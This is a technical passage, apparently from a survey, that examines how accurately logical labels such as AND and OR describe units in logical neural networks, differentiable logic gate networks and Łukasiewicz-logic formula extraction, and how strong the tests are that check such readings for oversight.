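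One remedy clips the output but calculates the gradient as if it were unclipped. Another is the tailored activation function, which replaces the clipped line with three connected sloping lines. It takes the weighted sum of the inputs, and its corners move as the weights change. For two weights of 1 and α = 0.8, the function maps a sum of 0 to 0, 1.2 to 0.2, 1.6 to 0.8 and 2 to 1. The slopes are about 0.17, 1.5 and 0.5, so the gradient never vanishes, and the weights only have to be non-negative.

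Riegel and colleagues write that this function "guarantees classical inputs produce classical results", but their appendix explains that this is true for equal weights and not in general. The function uses only the largest weight to set the boundary of the false region. With weights of 1 and 0.2 and α = 0.8, a fully true first input and a fully false second input give 0.83, so the "AND" counts as true even though one input is false. They consider this desirable, because a small weight should mean little influence. A supervisor who read the unit as "the light is red and a pedestrian is present" would still predict its output wrongly in this case. For inputs of exactly 0 and 1, the label AND is safe only if every weight is at least α times the largest.

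### Relaxing the constraints to fit data

The original constraints do not allow a weight of 0, so training cannot discard an irrelevant condition. Riegel and colleagues therefore add a slack variable sᵢ for each input, which relaxes the one-false constraint to β − α·wᵢ − sᵢ ≤ 1 − α. The loss includes a penalty proportional to sᵢ·wᵢ. An input with a weight of 0 adds no penalty, and the neuron is then an AND of the remaining inputs.

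If a weight and its slack are both above 0, the neuron is no longer a full AND. For example, with α = 0.8, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and β = 1.2, the second input needs a slack of 0.6, which adds 0.3 to the loss before scaling. When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the output is 0.7 instead of a value below 0.2. Training will keep these values if they improve the fit to the data by more than the penalty adds to the loss, so how often this happens depends on how the developer scales the penalty.

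A developer can easily detect this kind of failure without test data by putting the trained weights and bias into the original constraints and checking which ones fail.

### Experiments

Riegel and colleagues reused eight of the 14 people from the 2016 Logic Tensor Networks experiment, in which "smoking causes cancer" had a satisfaction of 77%. The LNN put bounds of 0.57 and 1 on that rule's truth value and removed every contradiction, partly by loosening the recorded facts. For example, "f smokes", recorded as true, ended with bounds of 0.58 and 0.82. In a version with eight rules, allowing gradients in the clipped regions made training slightly faster but loosened the facts and rules more.

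The eight-rule version also shows how a label can become slightly wrong. It used α = 1 and β = 1. With these settings, the constraints require every weight to be at least 1, but some learned weights were about 0.96. A fully true input with that weight gives an OR the value 0.96, which does not count as true when α is 1.

Two other tests concerned reasoning from given rules. On 14 queries about a synthetic university with 102,707 facts, the LNN found every correct answer and no wrong ones, as did one of three conventional reasoning programs. When the experimenters added a false rule, the LNN located the resulting contradiction, reduced that rule's weight and again answered every query correctly. It also proved all 25 theorems selected from a standard library, but these were the problems left after excluding those that used functions or equality, and all had the lowest difficulty rating. These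 results support the connectives and the inference procedure, but they don't test learned concepts because the symbols were supplied.

Sen and colleagues used LNNs to learn rules. They added layers that can produce only weights and biases within the constraints, so training cannot violate the constraints and needs no slack. In a grid game with α = 0.8, the system learned to go south if the target lies to the south and no obstacle is in the way. It learned almost perfect rules from 20 training grids, far fewer than a system that used the product AND needed. The separate unit that selected the conditions for each rule kept only the constraint that weights cannot be negative.

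That unit also produced their best-known results, on filling gaps in databases of facts. On the largest dataset, the system scored 30.7 out of 100 for ranking correct answers near the top, compared with 28.8 for the best competing system. But for this task a single selection unit weighted whole chains of facts, so the scores are not evidence for the constrained AND. The learned rules are easy to read, though some are odd, such as one that predicts where a film was released from where a crew member got married.

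Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy*, applied LNNs to heating and cooling. In one test, an agent had to learn when a mystery switch has an effect. It started from the template "cold AND red", and training set the weight of the irrelevant "red" to 0. In another, a controller started from "if it is hot and a random condition holds, turn on the air conditioning" and learned to ignore the random condition. The weights ended at 0 or 1 in both tests, so the learned rules were exact. But each task had an exact logical solution, and Graf and Emami leave open whether this would happen with noisy, incomplete data. Even here, a reader has to label each unit from its trained weights, because the unit called AND in the first template now passes on only "cold".

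*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) reports that the rigid structure of a related design makes learning harder but the result directly readable. On one benchmark, the design used about 9 rules and had a classification score of 99.3, while a rival called RRL used about 462 rules and scored 99.5. RRL adds up its many small rules in a final linear layer, so reading them one at a time reveals little about how it classifies an example. The paper also measures how many of the known true rules each system recovers, which is a stricter test than accuracy because different rules can classify the same examples equally well.

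### The guarantee does not cover atoms

The constraints apply only to the connectives, so an LNN can have a perfect AND whose "red light" input responds to brake lights. Graf and Emami avoided this problem by defining "cold" by hand as an indoor temperature below the desired one, so the label is correct as long as the thermometer is accurate.

Learned atoms are less secure even when their inputs are plain measurements. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, trained LNNs to predict diabetes from the records of 768 women. Their best models were right 80.5% of the time, compared with 77.0% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. But the two may have been scored on different sets of patients, because the LNN figure matches 124 of the 154 test patients, while the random forest's matches 591 of all 768.

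Lu and colleagues present the learned thresholds as direct insights into how the model works. An atom such as "glucose is above θ" has the truth value g·σ(g − θ), where g is the glucose level, θ is learned and σ is the sigmoid function. If g and θ both lie between 0 and 1, this value can never exceed 0.73. A level of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 gives only 0.31, so the statement reads as false even though the level is above the threshold. One of the two best models joins four such atoms with AND, which requires α to be above 0.8, so none of the four can ever count as true. The all-true constraint therefore applies to no patient, and the readable formula does not guarantee what the model does when all four measurements are high.

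## Logic gate networks: soft gates read as hard ones

One way to make the label "AND" accurate is to constrain a neuron's weights. A blunter way is to train a loosely defined unit and then replace it with a real AND gate, as differentiable logic gate networks do. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2022) introduced these networks mainly for speed, and its finished networks classify over a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core. Other researchers also recommend the method for its transparency, because the finished networks contain only logic gates.

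Each unit has two inputs, chosen at random before training and then kept fixed. There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, including AND, OR, XOR (true when exactly one input is true), functions that pass on or negate one input, and the constants TRUE and FALSE. Each function has a soft version in product logic, such as a·b for AND and a + b − 2a·b for XOR. A unit computes all 16 soft versions and outputs their weighted average. Training adjusts the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. After training, the developer hardens the network by replacing each unit with its most heavily weighted gate. The last layer has a group of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

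### A unit that is half AND and half OR

Suppose training leaves a unit with half its weight on AND and half on OR. It computes (a·b)/2 + (a + b − a·b)/2 = (a + b)/2, the average of its inputs, which is neither AND nor OR. If a is 1 and b is 0, the unit outputs 0.5 during training. After hardening, it outputs 0 if the tie goes to AND and 1 if it goes to OR.

The heaviest gate can describe a unit poorly even when there is no tie. For example, the unit in the last column of this table has 0.4 of its weight on AND, 0.3 on OR and 0.3 on XOR.

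| a, b | AND | OR | Half AND, half OR | 0.4 AND, 0.3 OR, 0.3 XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

On the threshold reading this unit is an OR, because its rounded outputs match OR in every row. Hardening turns it into an AND.

A unit with half its weight on "pass on a" and half on "pass on b" also computes (a + b)/2, so two units with identical behaviour can harden into different gates. This happens because 16 weights describe a function with only four degrees of freedom, one for each row of the truth table. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2026) traces several problems of these networks to this redundancy. Its replacement for the 16 weights makes the model four times smaller and needs 8.5 times fewer training steps.

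### What the discretization gap measures

The discretization gap is the soft network's accuracy minus the hardened network's. It measures how wrong the gate labels were across the whole network before hardening, because hardening would change nothing if every unit already computed the gate it was named after.

The accuracy gap between the soft and hard networks can miss mislabelled units, because a mislabelled unit lowers accuracy only if the error survives all later layers and changes which class gets the most votes. Petersen and colleagues found a gap below 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and observed that most units settle on one gate. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 12 layers of 256,000 units on the CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how evenly each unit's weight was spread over the 16 gates. In 49.81% of units, the weight was about as spread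 out after training as in a new, random unit, so the gate label was close to arbitrary for almost half the network. They call these gates "unused", although such units still pass their blends on to the rest of the soft network. This result would be hard to guess from the final gaps they list for smaller networks, which are at most about three points.

The gap also depends on which inputs we test. In one of those smaller networks, hardening left accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images at 100% but lowered accuracy on new images from 52.04% to 50.72%. Checking the labels only on the training images would have revealed no error.

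### Making training use one gate at a time

Yousefi and colleagues reduced the gap by 98% and left no gates unused. During training, their method adds random noise to the 16 scores that determine a unit's weights and uses only the gate with the highest noisy score. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which makes the chance of choosing each gate equal to its weight. A unit with weights of 0.7 on AND and 0.3 on OR therefore acts as a pure AND in about 70% of training passes and as a pure OR in the rest.

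Choosing a single gate has no useful derivative, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice the same. The method therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the output from the chosen gate but calculates the gradient as if the unit had output the blend. The network trained 4.5 times faster.

Yousefi and colleagues credit the noise, arguing that it steers training towards solutions that small changes in the weights barely affect. Kim (2026) disputes this in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*. Kim trained networks with and without noise, using either a blend of gates or a single gate to produce each unit's output. The table shows the gap in percentage points on MNIST images with black-and-white pixels, at the highest temperature tested. Higher temperatures spread the weights more evenly.

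| Output during training | Noise | Largest gap during training | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | no | 24 | 0.6 |
| Blend | yes | 40 | 2.1 |
| Single gate | no | 0 | 0 |
| Single gate | yes | 1.1 | 0.0 |

In this test, noise widened the gap, and using a single gate removed all or nearly all of it. Kim attributes the gap to blending. The half-AND, half-OR unit can lower the loss by outputting 0.5 even if neither gate would work alone, but hardening then replaces the blend with a single gate, which training did not prepare the network for. This fits the evidence better than the noise explanation, although the final gaps were small in every condition and MNIST is an easy task.

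In single-gate methods, combining noise with a low temperature reduced accuracy from about 98% to 51%, because gradients kept reinforcing whichever gate the noise had selected. To prevent this, Kim's CAGE keeps the temperature high until the units have mostly settled, and its accuracy stayed at 98% at every setting.

Kim also isolates a smaller source of error, which arises when the network receives grey pixel values instead of 0s and 1s. Even a unit with all its weight on AND then computes a product, which may not match Boolean AND after rounding. On ordinary MNIST images, this added at most a few tenths of a point. With binary inputs and one gate per unit, every value in the network is exactly 0 or 1, so the labels are already exact during training.

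### Hardening gates before training ends

Another approach hardens part of the network early and lets the rest adapt. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, do this layer by layer. When the weights in the first layer stop changing much, they fix its gates, and the next layers train on exact 0s and 1s. They also let training choose each unit's inputs. In the resulting networks, often more than 90% of units have at least 95% of their weight on one gate with one pair of inputs.

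*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that a high weight on one gate doesn't make it safe to label the unit as that gate. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of 1,000 units, each with 99% of its weight on FALSE and 1% on TRUE. Each unit outputs 0.01, so the sum is 10, and we can choose the task so that 10 is the ideal value. Hardening makes every unit FALSE, which changes each output by only 0.01, but the changes are all in the same direction, so the sum falls to 0. A circuit with ten TRUE gates and 990 FALSE ones would give the ideal sum, but choosing the gate with the most weight for each unit separately can't find it.

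Gerlach then hardened single units in trained networks and recorded how the loss changed. How evenly a unit's weight was spread predicted the change poorly, with rank correlations between 0.05 and 0.37 across the layers of one network (1 would mean the same ordering). An estimate based on the gradient of the loss predicted it much better, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.99. Gerlach's method, TaskFreeze, uses this estimate to fix a unit's gate once doing so looks likely to lower the loss. The table compares the accuracy of the hardened circuits on CIFAR-10 for two sizes of Wang and colleagues' design and for an older design built from small trees of gates.

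| When the gates become hard | Compact, small | Compact, medium | Trees, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training (standard) | 64.63% | 67.67% | 59.29% |
| All at once, partway through | 66.41% | 69.26% | 60.50% |
| Layer by layer | 64.10% | 67.67% | 60.63% |
| Unit by unit, by predicted loss (TaskFreeze) | 66.25% | 69.34% | 60.76% |
| Single gates throughout (CAGE) | 63.32% | 68.23% | 59.98% |

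Fixing all the gates at once did about as well as TaskFreeze, so most of the benefit seems to come from training the network with hard gates for a while. The layer-by-layer result for the small compact network is less bad than it looks, since it rose to 65.99% when the inputs no longer changed after hardening began.

In Kim's tests CAGE ended with almost no gap, but in this table it produced a worse circuit than the standard method in the first column. A small gap means that the soft network resembled its labels, even if the labelled circuit is a poor one.

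The choice of fuzzy operators affects which circuit training finds, but not what the circuit's labels mean after hardening. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks Based on Fuzzy Łukasiewicz T-norm* (Nguy and Wasilewski, 2025) compares MNIST networks of 384,000 units trained with different operator families. After hardening, accuracy was 97.6% with product operators, 95.1% with Łukasiewicz and 93.3% with min. Starting the Łukasiewicz units mostly as pass-throughs, which let gradients through, raised that network's accuracy to 97.4%. All the families agree at 0 and 1, so the hardened circuits use the same 16 kinds of gate.

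### Reading a hardened circuit

Every gate in a hardened network computes exactly the connective it is labelled with. A gate labelled AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, on any image and also when an experimenter sets the inputs by hand. Neither constrained neurons nor fuzzy losses give labels this exact. Nguy and Wasilewski conclude that these networks have "intrinsic transparency" and suit explainable AI, but they do not test whether a person can use a circuit to predict its answers.

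Size is the most obvious obstacle to reading a logic gate network. Petersen and colleagues' networks for image recognition have between 48,000 and 5.12 million gates. Because every gate has two inputs, a gate in the sixth layer can depend on 2⁶ = 64 input bits, and its truth table would then have 2⁶⁴ rows, or about 18 quintillion. The predicted class depends on a vote among many such gates.

The inputs do not help much either. For photographs, each input bit records something like "the green value of this pixel is above 0.5". That is a correct atom label, but a large CIFAR-10 model has 95,232 such bits, and random wiring pairs them without regard to what the picture shows. The gates in between have no names. A reader who traces one may correctly learn that it fires when one corner of the image is bright and a pixel near the centre is dark, but learn little about what distinguishes a ship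 from a frog. Learned wiring raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by an average of 2.73 points in Wang and colleagues' tests, but training selects the connections for accuracy, not legibility.

Many correctly labelled gates also do little. Wang and colleagues shrank a circuit from 48,000 gates to 27,000 by removing gates that could not affect the output and gates that only pass on or negate an input. Nguy and Wasilewski found that pass-through gates dominated the networks they had initialized with such gates. In the last layer of Yousefi and colleagues' network, the most common gate was TRUE, which adds the same amount to its class's score for every image.

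The circuit is also only one of many correct descriptions of the same computation. We can replace any gate below the last layer with its negation and adjust the gates that receive its output, and the network will give the same answers. For example, if a gate outputs z = NOT x instead of x, a later gate "x AND y" becomes "y AND NOT z". A network with 40,000 gates below the last layer therefore has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions with identical wiring and answers but different gate labels. Repeating these changes can turn an AND into an OR, but never into an XOR or a pass-through. Petersen and colleagues' report that XOR and its negation were the most frequent gates in the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network therefore describes the computation. But whether a gate in an earlier layer is an AND or an OR depends partly on which of its inputs' two states we call true.

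But a patient person could work through a small circuit with named inputs. Petersen and colleagues needed only 72 or 144 gates for the MONK problems, three classic puzzles about objects with six attributes.

### What a solver can prove

A computer can reason about a circuit even when people can't read it. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a SAT solver, which either finds values that make a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist. They tested hardened networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five tabular tasks, such as predicting income or credit risk.

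One question was whether changing only a person's ethnicity could change a confident prediction. The formula contained two copies of the circuit, one for each version of the person, and required the two versions to match in everything except ethnicity. It also required the two predictions to differ and the first to have a confidence above some threshold. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the 1s in the last layer. If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, no such pair exists among all possible inputs, including people unlike anyone in the data.

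For each network, they searched for the lowest threshold at which this proof succeeds. Within an eight-hour limit, they found it for ethnicity in all the networks except those for German credit data with more than 100 gates per layer. Individual questions about one of the largest networks for predicting reoffending took less than ten seconds. They contrast this with an earlier study of ordinary neural networks on similar tasks, in which the solver always found a counterexample or ran out of time. But that study tested for fairness at every level of confidence, which is harder to satisfy.

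Kresse and colleagues also checked whether any input could reach the confidence threshold they had found, because otherwise the guarantee would be vacuous. For fairness, some inputs could. They also tested robustness, allowing each numerical feature to move by up to five steps on a coarse scale. On the two-class income task, no input could reach the required confidence when features could move by four or five steps, so the guarantee applied to no inputs.

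These proofs require the inputs to have names, though nobody has to understand the gates. A developer can write down a property about ethnicity because "ethnicity" is a column in the table. Kresse and colleagues leave complex images for future work, and speed is only part of the difficulty with them. To prove that a network taking camera images obeys "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, stop", a developer would first need a formula that picks out pedestrians from pixel thresholds. People usually train a network because they don't have such a formula.

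## Extracting fuzzy formulas from ordinary networks

Logic gate networks become exact circuits because their developers replace every unit with a gate. An analyst can also leave an ordinary network unchanged and look for a formula that computes the same function. Robert McNaughton's 1951 theorem determines when such a formula exists in Łukasiewicz logic. AND and OR here mean the Łukasiewicz operators.

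### McNaughton's theorem

McNaughton proved that a function from [0,1]ⁿ to [0,1] is the truth function of some Łukasiewicz formula exactly when it is continuous and piecewise linear with integer coefficients. This means that at every point the function equals one of finitely many expressions m₁x₁ + … + mₙxₙ + b, where b and every mᵢ are integers. It is surprising that every such function has a formula. The converse is easy to show, because the Łukasiewicz operators have these properties and combining them preserves the properties.

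Let clip(t) be t limited to the range from 0 to 1. A neuron that applies clip to a weighted sum with integer weights and an integer bias meets McNaughton's conditions, and so does a network of such neurons. Three small neurons show how the reading works:

- clip(x + y − 1) is x AND y, by the definition of AND.
- clip(x − y) is x AND NOT y, because NOT y is 1 − y and x + (1 − y) − 1 = x − y.
- clip(2x) is x OR x, because OR adds its inputs and stops at 1.

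The Łukasiewicz OR is not idempotent, so a reader who simplifies "x OR x" to x changes the function.

The effect can be much larger. Zhang and Bölcskei extract the formula (x OR x) AND NOT (x AND x) from a small network. In Boolean logic, this reduces to "x and not x", which is never true. But the network's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. On the threshold reading, the formula is true for every x between 1/4 and 3/4. It describes the network exactly only if the reader treats the connectives as arithmetic operations.

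### The extraction algorithm

Zhang and Bölcskei's algorithm has three steps, which are simplest for integer weights. The first replaces ReLU units with clipped ones. The network's inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the weighted sum t entering each unit has a maximum. If that maximum is between 1 and 2, the unit becomes clip(t) + clip(t − 1). For t = 1.7, this gives 1 + 0.7. Developers can therefore train with ordinary ReLU units and avoid the vanishing derivatives of Łukasiewicz operators.

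The second step finds a formula for each clipped neuron by removing one unit of weight at a time. If f is the weighted sum, x is an input with a positive integer weight, and g = f − x, then

clip(f) = (clip(g) OR x) AND clip(g + 1).

Repeating this eventually leaves only single variables and constants. The third step substitutes the formulas of one layer into those of the next.

Removing y from the neuron clip(y + z − x) leaves clip(z − x), which is z AND NOT x, and clip(z − x + 1), which is z OR NOT x. The neuron's formula is therefore ((z AND NOT x) OR y) AND (z OR NOT x).

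An earlier method could not read this neuron exactly. Leandro (2018), in *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics*, classified neurons with weights of 1 and −1 by their bias. With p positive and n negative weights, a neuron is an AND if its bias is 1 − p and an OR if its bias is n. Here the AND would need a bias of −1 and the OR a bias of 1, but the bias is 0. Leandro's method then splits the neuron into pairs of two-input connectives, which gives three candidates:

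| Candidate | Input on which it fails | Neuron | Candidate's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| z OR (y AND NOT x) | x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z AND (y OR NOT x) | x = 0, y = 1, z = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (y OR z) AND NOT x | x = 1, y = 1, z = 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each candidate is wrong on one of the eight Boolean inputs. Leandro scored such approximations by e^(−error), where the error is the mean absolute difference. All three score 0.88 on these inputs. He concluded that networks of this kind can express more than Łukasiewicz logic can. McNaughton's theorem rules that out, and x and z only have to appear twice in the exact formula above.

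### How large the formulas become

Zhang and Bölcskei measure a formula's length by counting how often variables occur in it. If the absolute values of a neuron's weights add up to m, their algorithm gives the neuron a formula of length at most 2^m − 1. For a neuron with ten weights of 3, that limit is over a billion.

The length of the extracted formula also depends on the network's architecture. Zhang and Bölcskei compare two networks that compute the same zigzag function with 2^s straight pieces. One repeats the contradiction-like formula above s times in successive layers, and its extracted formula has length 4^s. The other has a single hidden layer, and its formula's length grows like 2^(2^(s+1)). For 32 pieces, x occurs 1,024 times in the deep network's formula and on the order of 18 quintillion times in the shallow one's.

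Zhang and Bölcskei also generated random formulas with 4 to 14 variable occurrences, built deep networks from them, and ran the extraction. The extracted formulas were almost as short as the originals, which shows that extraction can reverse the construction. They infer that the algorithm can recover logical structure from training data, but that is a much harder task, and these networks were never trained on data.

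Preto and Finger avoid the growth by representing the network with an output formula and a set of side conditions, which can introduce new variables, instead of a single formula. To express x/3, for example, they add a variable z and require that z OR z OR z equals x and that z is at most 1/3. Without the second condition, z could be anything from 1/3 to 1 when x = 1. They also keep the number of neurons fixed by dividing each hidden neuron's output by its maximum and multiplying the next layer's weights on that output by the same number.

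Constructing the formula took less than five seconds on average for random networks of 500 neurons. The program approximates weights by fractions of limited size, so the formula can differ slightly from the network. Verification software can use the formula, for example to check robustness. The formula is less helpful to a human reader, because it follows the network neuron by neuron and is about as hard to read as the weights.

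An older representation divides the input space into regions and gives a linear function for each. Preto and Finger suggest that it may offer other ways to interpret a network because it does not copy the network's architecture. But one of their random networks, with only 35 hidden neurons, had 638 regions.

### Weights that are not whole numbers

Ordinary training almost never produces integer weights. The neuron clip(0.5x + 0.5y) computes the average of its inputs, so it outputs 0.5 when x is 1 and y is 0. A Łukasiewicz formula can only output 0 or 1 when all its inputs are 0 or 1, so no such formula describes this neuron.

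McNaughton's result covers integer coefficients, and Heiman and colleagues trace later results that extend the logic to rational and then real weights. The logic for rational weights adds operators that divide a truth value by a whole number, and the logic for real weights adds multiplication by any number from 0 to 1.

With division, Zhang and Bölcskei's algorithm extracts the formula "half of (x OR y), OR half of (x AND y)" from the averaging neuron. The shorter formula "half of x, OR half of y" computes the same function. The first formula makes the neuron look like the half-AND, half-OR logic gate unit, which computes the same average, while the second makes it look like a weak OR.

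The choice of logical language also affects the formula's length. For clip(0.37x + 0.52y), the rational version of the algorithm multiplies the weights by their common denominator, 100. It then needs 100 integer neurons with weights of 37 and 52, whose formulas could in principle each reach a length of 2^89 − 1. In the real logic, the formula is just "0.37x OR 0.52y", which is short and exact. But it restates the neuron's weights in logical notation, so a person still has to multiply and add to predict the output.

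Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) show in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* that, apart from certain degenerate cases, two networks with integer weights compute the same function on [0,1]ⁿ exactly when the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic can turn one network's formula into the other's. One of these axioms equates (x AND NOT y) OR y with (y AND NOT x) OR x. Both formulas equal max(x, y), although the first seems to give priority to y and the second to x.

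A flat formula describes only the relation between inputs and outputs. A layered graph that stores a separate formula for each neuron retains enough information to reconstruct the original network. An experimenter can also compare this graph with the network's hidden values, which is impossible with the flat formula alone.

### Rounding the weights

Rounding the weights to whole numbers also gives a readable formula, but it can change the connective. The neuron clip(0.6x + 0.7y − 0.4) outputs 0.9 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.3 when only one is, so on the threshold reading it is an AND for Boolean inputs. Rounding gives clip(x + y), which is an OR.

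The alternative is to drive the weights to whole numbers during training. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* dates this idea to 2009 and tests three newer versions. One test was to recover two known formulas from their truth tables. The most exact version recovered one formula in 1 of 10 attempts and the other in 5 of 10.

In tests on six standard datasets, the same version reached whole-number weights in all ten runs on one dataset and in none on another. The other two versions always reached them, but often left neurons that didn't match any single connective. One of these two gave the same answer for every case on five of the six datasets. Whole-number weights are therefore not evidence that a network has learned a useful rule.

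The paper describes only one formula as fully exact. It comes from MONK-3, a puzzle about classifying robots, and is NOT (one particular body shape OR one particular jacket colour). This formula classified 97.2% of the test cases correctly, although the ten runs averaged 71.4%.

The remaining 2.8% is better explained by a missing part of the rule than by noisy labels, the paper's explanation. By the puzzle's published definition, a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is green and it holds a sword, or if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal. The extracted formula has the form of the second half. The first half adds only 12 of the 432 possible robots to those covered by the second, which is 2.8%. The formula can therefore describe the network faithfully even if the network has missed part of the rule.

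### Activation functions that name their connective

Some designers put the choice of connective into the activation function, so that a single learned number tells the reader which one a unit computes. Godfrey and Gashler (2017), in *A parameterized activation function for learning fuzzy logic operations*, represent false as −1 and true as 1 and give each unit the function

(x + α)(y + α)/(|α| + 1) − |α|.

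At α = 1 this is a product-style AND. At α = 0 it is true when the inputs match, and at α = −1 it is true when both are false. Training uses gradient descent to adjust α and the weights that select and combine the units. Godfrey and Gashler then round α and these weights to the nearest whole numbers and write down the resulting expression.

Rounding α can give the wrong formula for a unit. For example, a unit with α = 0.4 outputs 1 when both inputs are true, −1 when they differ and −0.14 when both are false, so with a cut-off at 0 it is an AND. Rounding α to 0 labels it "the inputs match", which would also be true when both are false.

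Godfrey and Gashler tested their rounded expressions and the trained networks on the same data. The last column follows from the two sets of error rates, because two classifiers must disagree at least as often as their error rates differ.

| Dataset | Error of the network | Error of the expression | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.77% | 2.84% | 0.07% |
| Diabetes | 22.79% | 35.06% | 12.27% |
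| Vehicle | 28.71% | 67.84% | 39.13% |
| Waveform | 15.27% | 68.43% | 53.16% |
| Yeast | 49.77% | 82.94% | 33.17% |

Godfrey and Gashler conclude that the learned parameters can be read as expressions that summarise what the network learned. Only the breast cancer result supports this, and even there the network and the expression could make different mistakes and so disagree on up to 5.6% of cases. On the three-class waveform task, the expression did no better than random guessing, which would be wrong about 67% of the time. Many expressions also contain sums that, as Godfrey and Gashler acknowledge, have no logical equivalent.

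Csiszár, Pusztaházi and colleagues (2022), in *Uninorm-like parametric activation functions for human-understandable neural models*, criticise those sums as hard to interpret. They keep most of the earlier architecture but use a smooth version of clip(x + y − α) in each unit. This function is OR at α = 0 and AND at α = 1. At α = 0.5 it is an operator they call "uni", which lets a high input compensate for a low one.

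Csiszár and colleagues applied the model to 12 datasets but published expressions for only four, omitting those that were too long or reduced to a constant. On three of the four, the network's error was within two percentage points of an ordinary network's. On the fourth, a dataset of voting records, its error was 29%, compared with 5% for the ordinary network. They report error rates only for the trained networks, not for the expressions, so their results don't show whether the rounding was as damaging as in the 2017 tests.

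Every connective in the four published expressions is "uni", so none of them contains an AND or an OR. The expression for diabetes is 1 − (feature 1 uni feature 6). If we ignore the smoothing and read it as a threshold, it is true exactly when the two rescaled features add up to less than 1. A doctor could easily apply that rule, but calling it a cut-off on a sum is clearer than giving it a logical name.

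## Testing a logical reading before relying on it for oversight

An overseer has to decide whether to trust a network, for example before a car company releases new driving software. If the overseer relies on the reading "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, stop", that reading has to hold on streets outside the training data. It also has to predict the effect of changes, such as an engineer correcting the "pedestrian" output by hand. Someone should notice any error in the reading before the car hits a person.

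The available tests differ greatly in strength. This table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What the tester does | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | looks up the rule's score on the training data | rules that never influenced the network, or that it satisfies vacuously |
| Held-out data | counts violations on new examples | rare inputs and reasoning shortcuts |
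| Counterexample search | changes inputs step by step to provoke a violation | violations that the search does not reach |
| Intervention | changes a unit's value and compares the output with the label's prediction | other labels that make the same predictions |
| Formal verification | proves that no violation exists within a stated range of inputs | inputs outside that range, and wrong atom labels |

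Interventions and verification are hard to rank because interventions check what units inside the network do, while verification usually checks only the network's outputs.

### Training loss and held-out data

A low loss on a rule is weak evidence because the rule may have had no gradient, as in several of van Krieken and colleagues' digit experiments. Counting violations on new examples is better. In a 2023 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on German traffic signs with the rule that each group of similar signs, such as speed limits, must be either very likely or very unlikely. Training with the rule raised the share of cases that satisfied it from 50% to between 74% and 78%, but lowered accuracy from 89.9% to between 85.3% and 88.4%. These scores are slightly optimistic because they are the best of the last ten passes through the data. Flinkow and colleagues warned that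 training with a logical loss does not guarantee that a property holds in all cases.

### Searching for violations and proving that there are none

Flinkow returned to the question in 2026 with other colleagues, using a formal verifier. Their main test used small networks for MNIST digits and a robustness rule that requires the correct digit to still get the highest score if each pixel changes by up to 0.2.

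Flinkow and colleagues tried to break this rule with random changes and with a guided search, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the rule's penalty while staying within the permitted range. They ran the search once with the loss each network had trained on and once with the loss from their own Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL).

They then used Marabou, a program that either proves the rule for an image or finds a violation. Once we fix which units of a ReLU network are on, only linear inequalities remain. A verifier can work through the combinations of on and off units, but their number can double with every unit, so Marabou sometimes ran out of time.

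The table gives the percentage of images that passed each test, averaged over five networks. DL2, an earlier logic designed for training networks, computes AND by adding penalties.

| Logic used in training | Accuracy | Random changes | Search, own loss | Search, QLL loss | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
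| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The networks trained with fuzzy logics seemed to obey the rule on 92% to 95% of images when their own losses guided the search for violations. The verifier proved the rule for none of the images it checked and left at most 0.5% undecided, so the rule was false for almost all of them. The search guided by the QLL loss also found violations for nearly every image.

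The fuzzy searches did little better than random changes. For the Gödel networks, 94.7% of images survived the search, compared with 95.3% for random changes. A developer who used the same fuzzy loss for training and testing would have reported that the network was robust, even though it was barely more robust than one trained without the rule.

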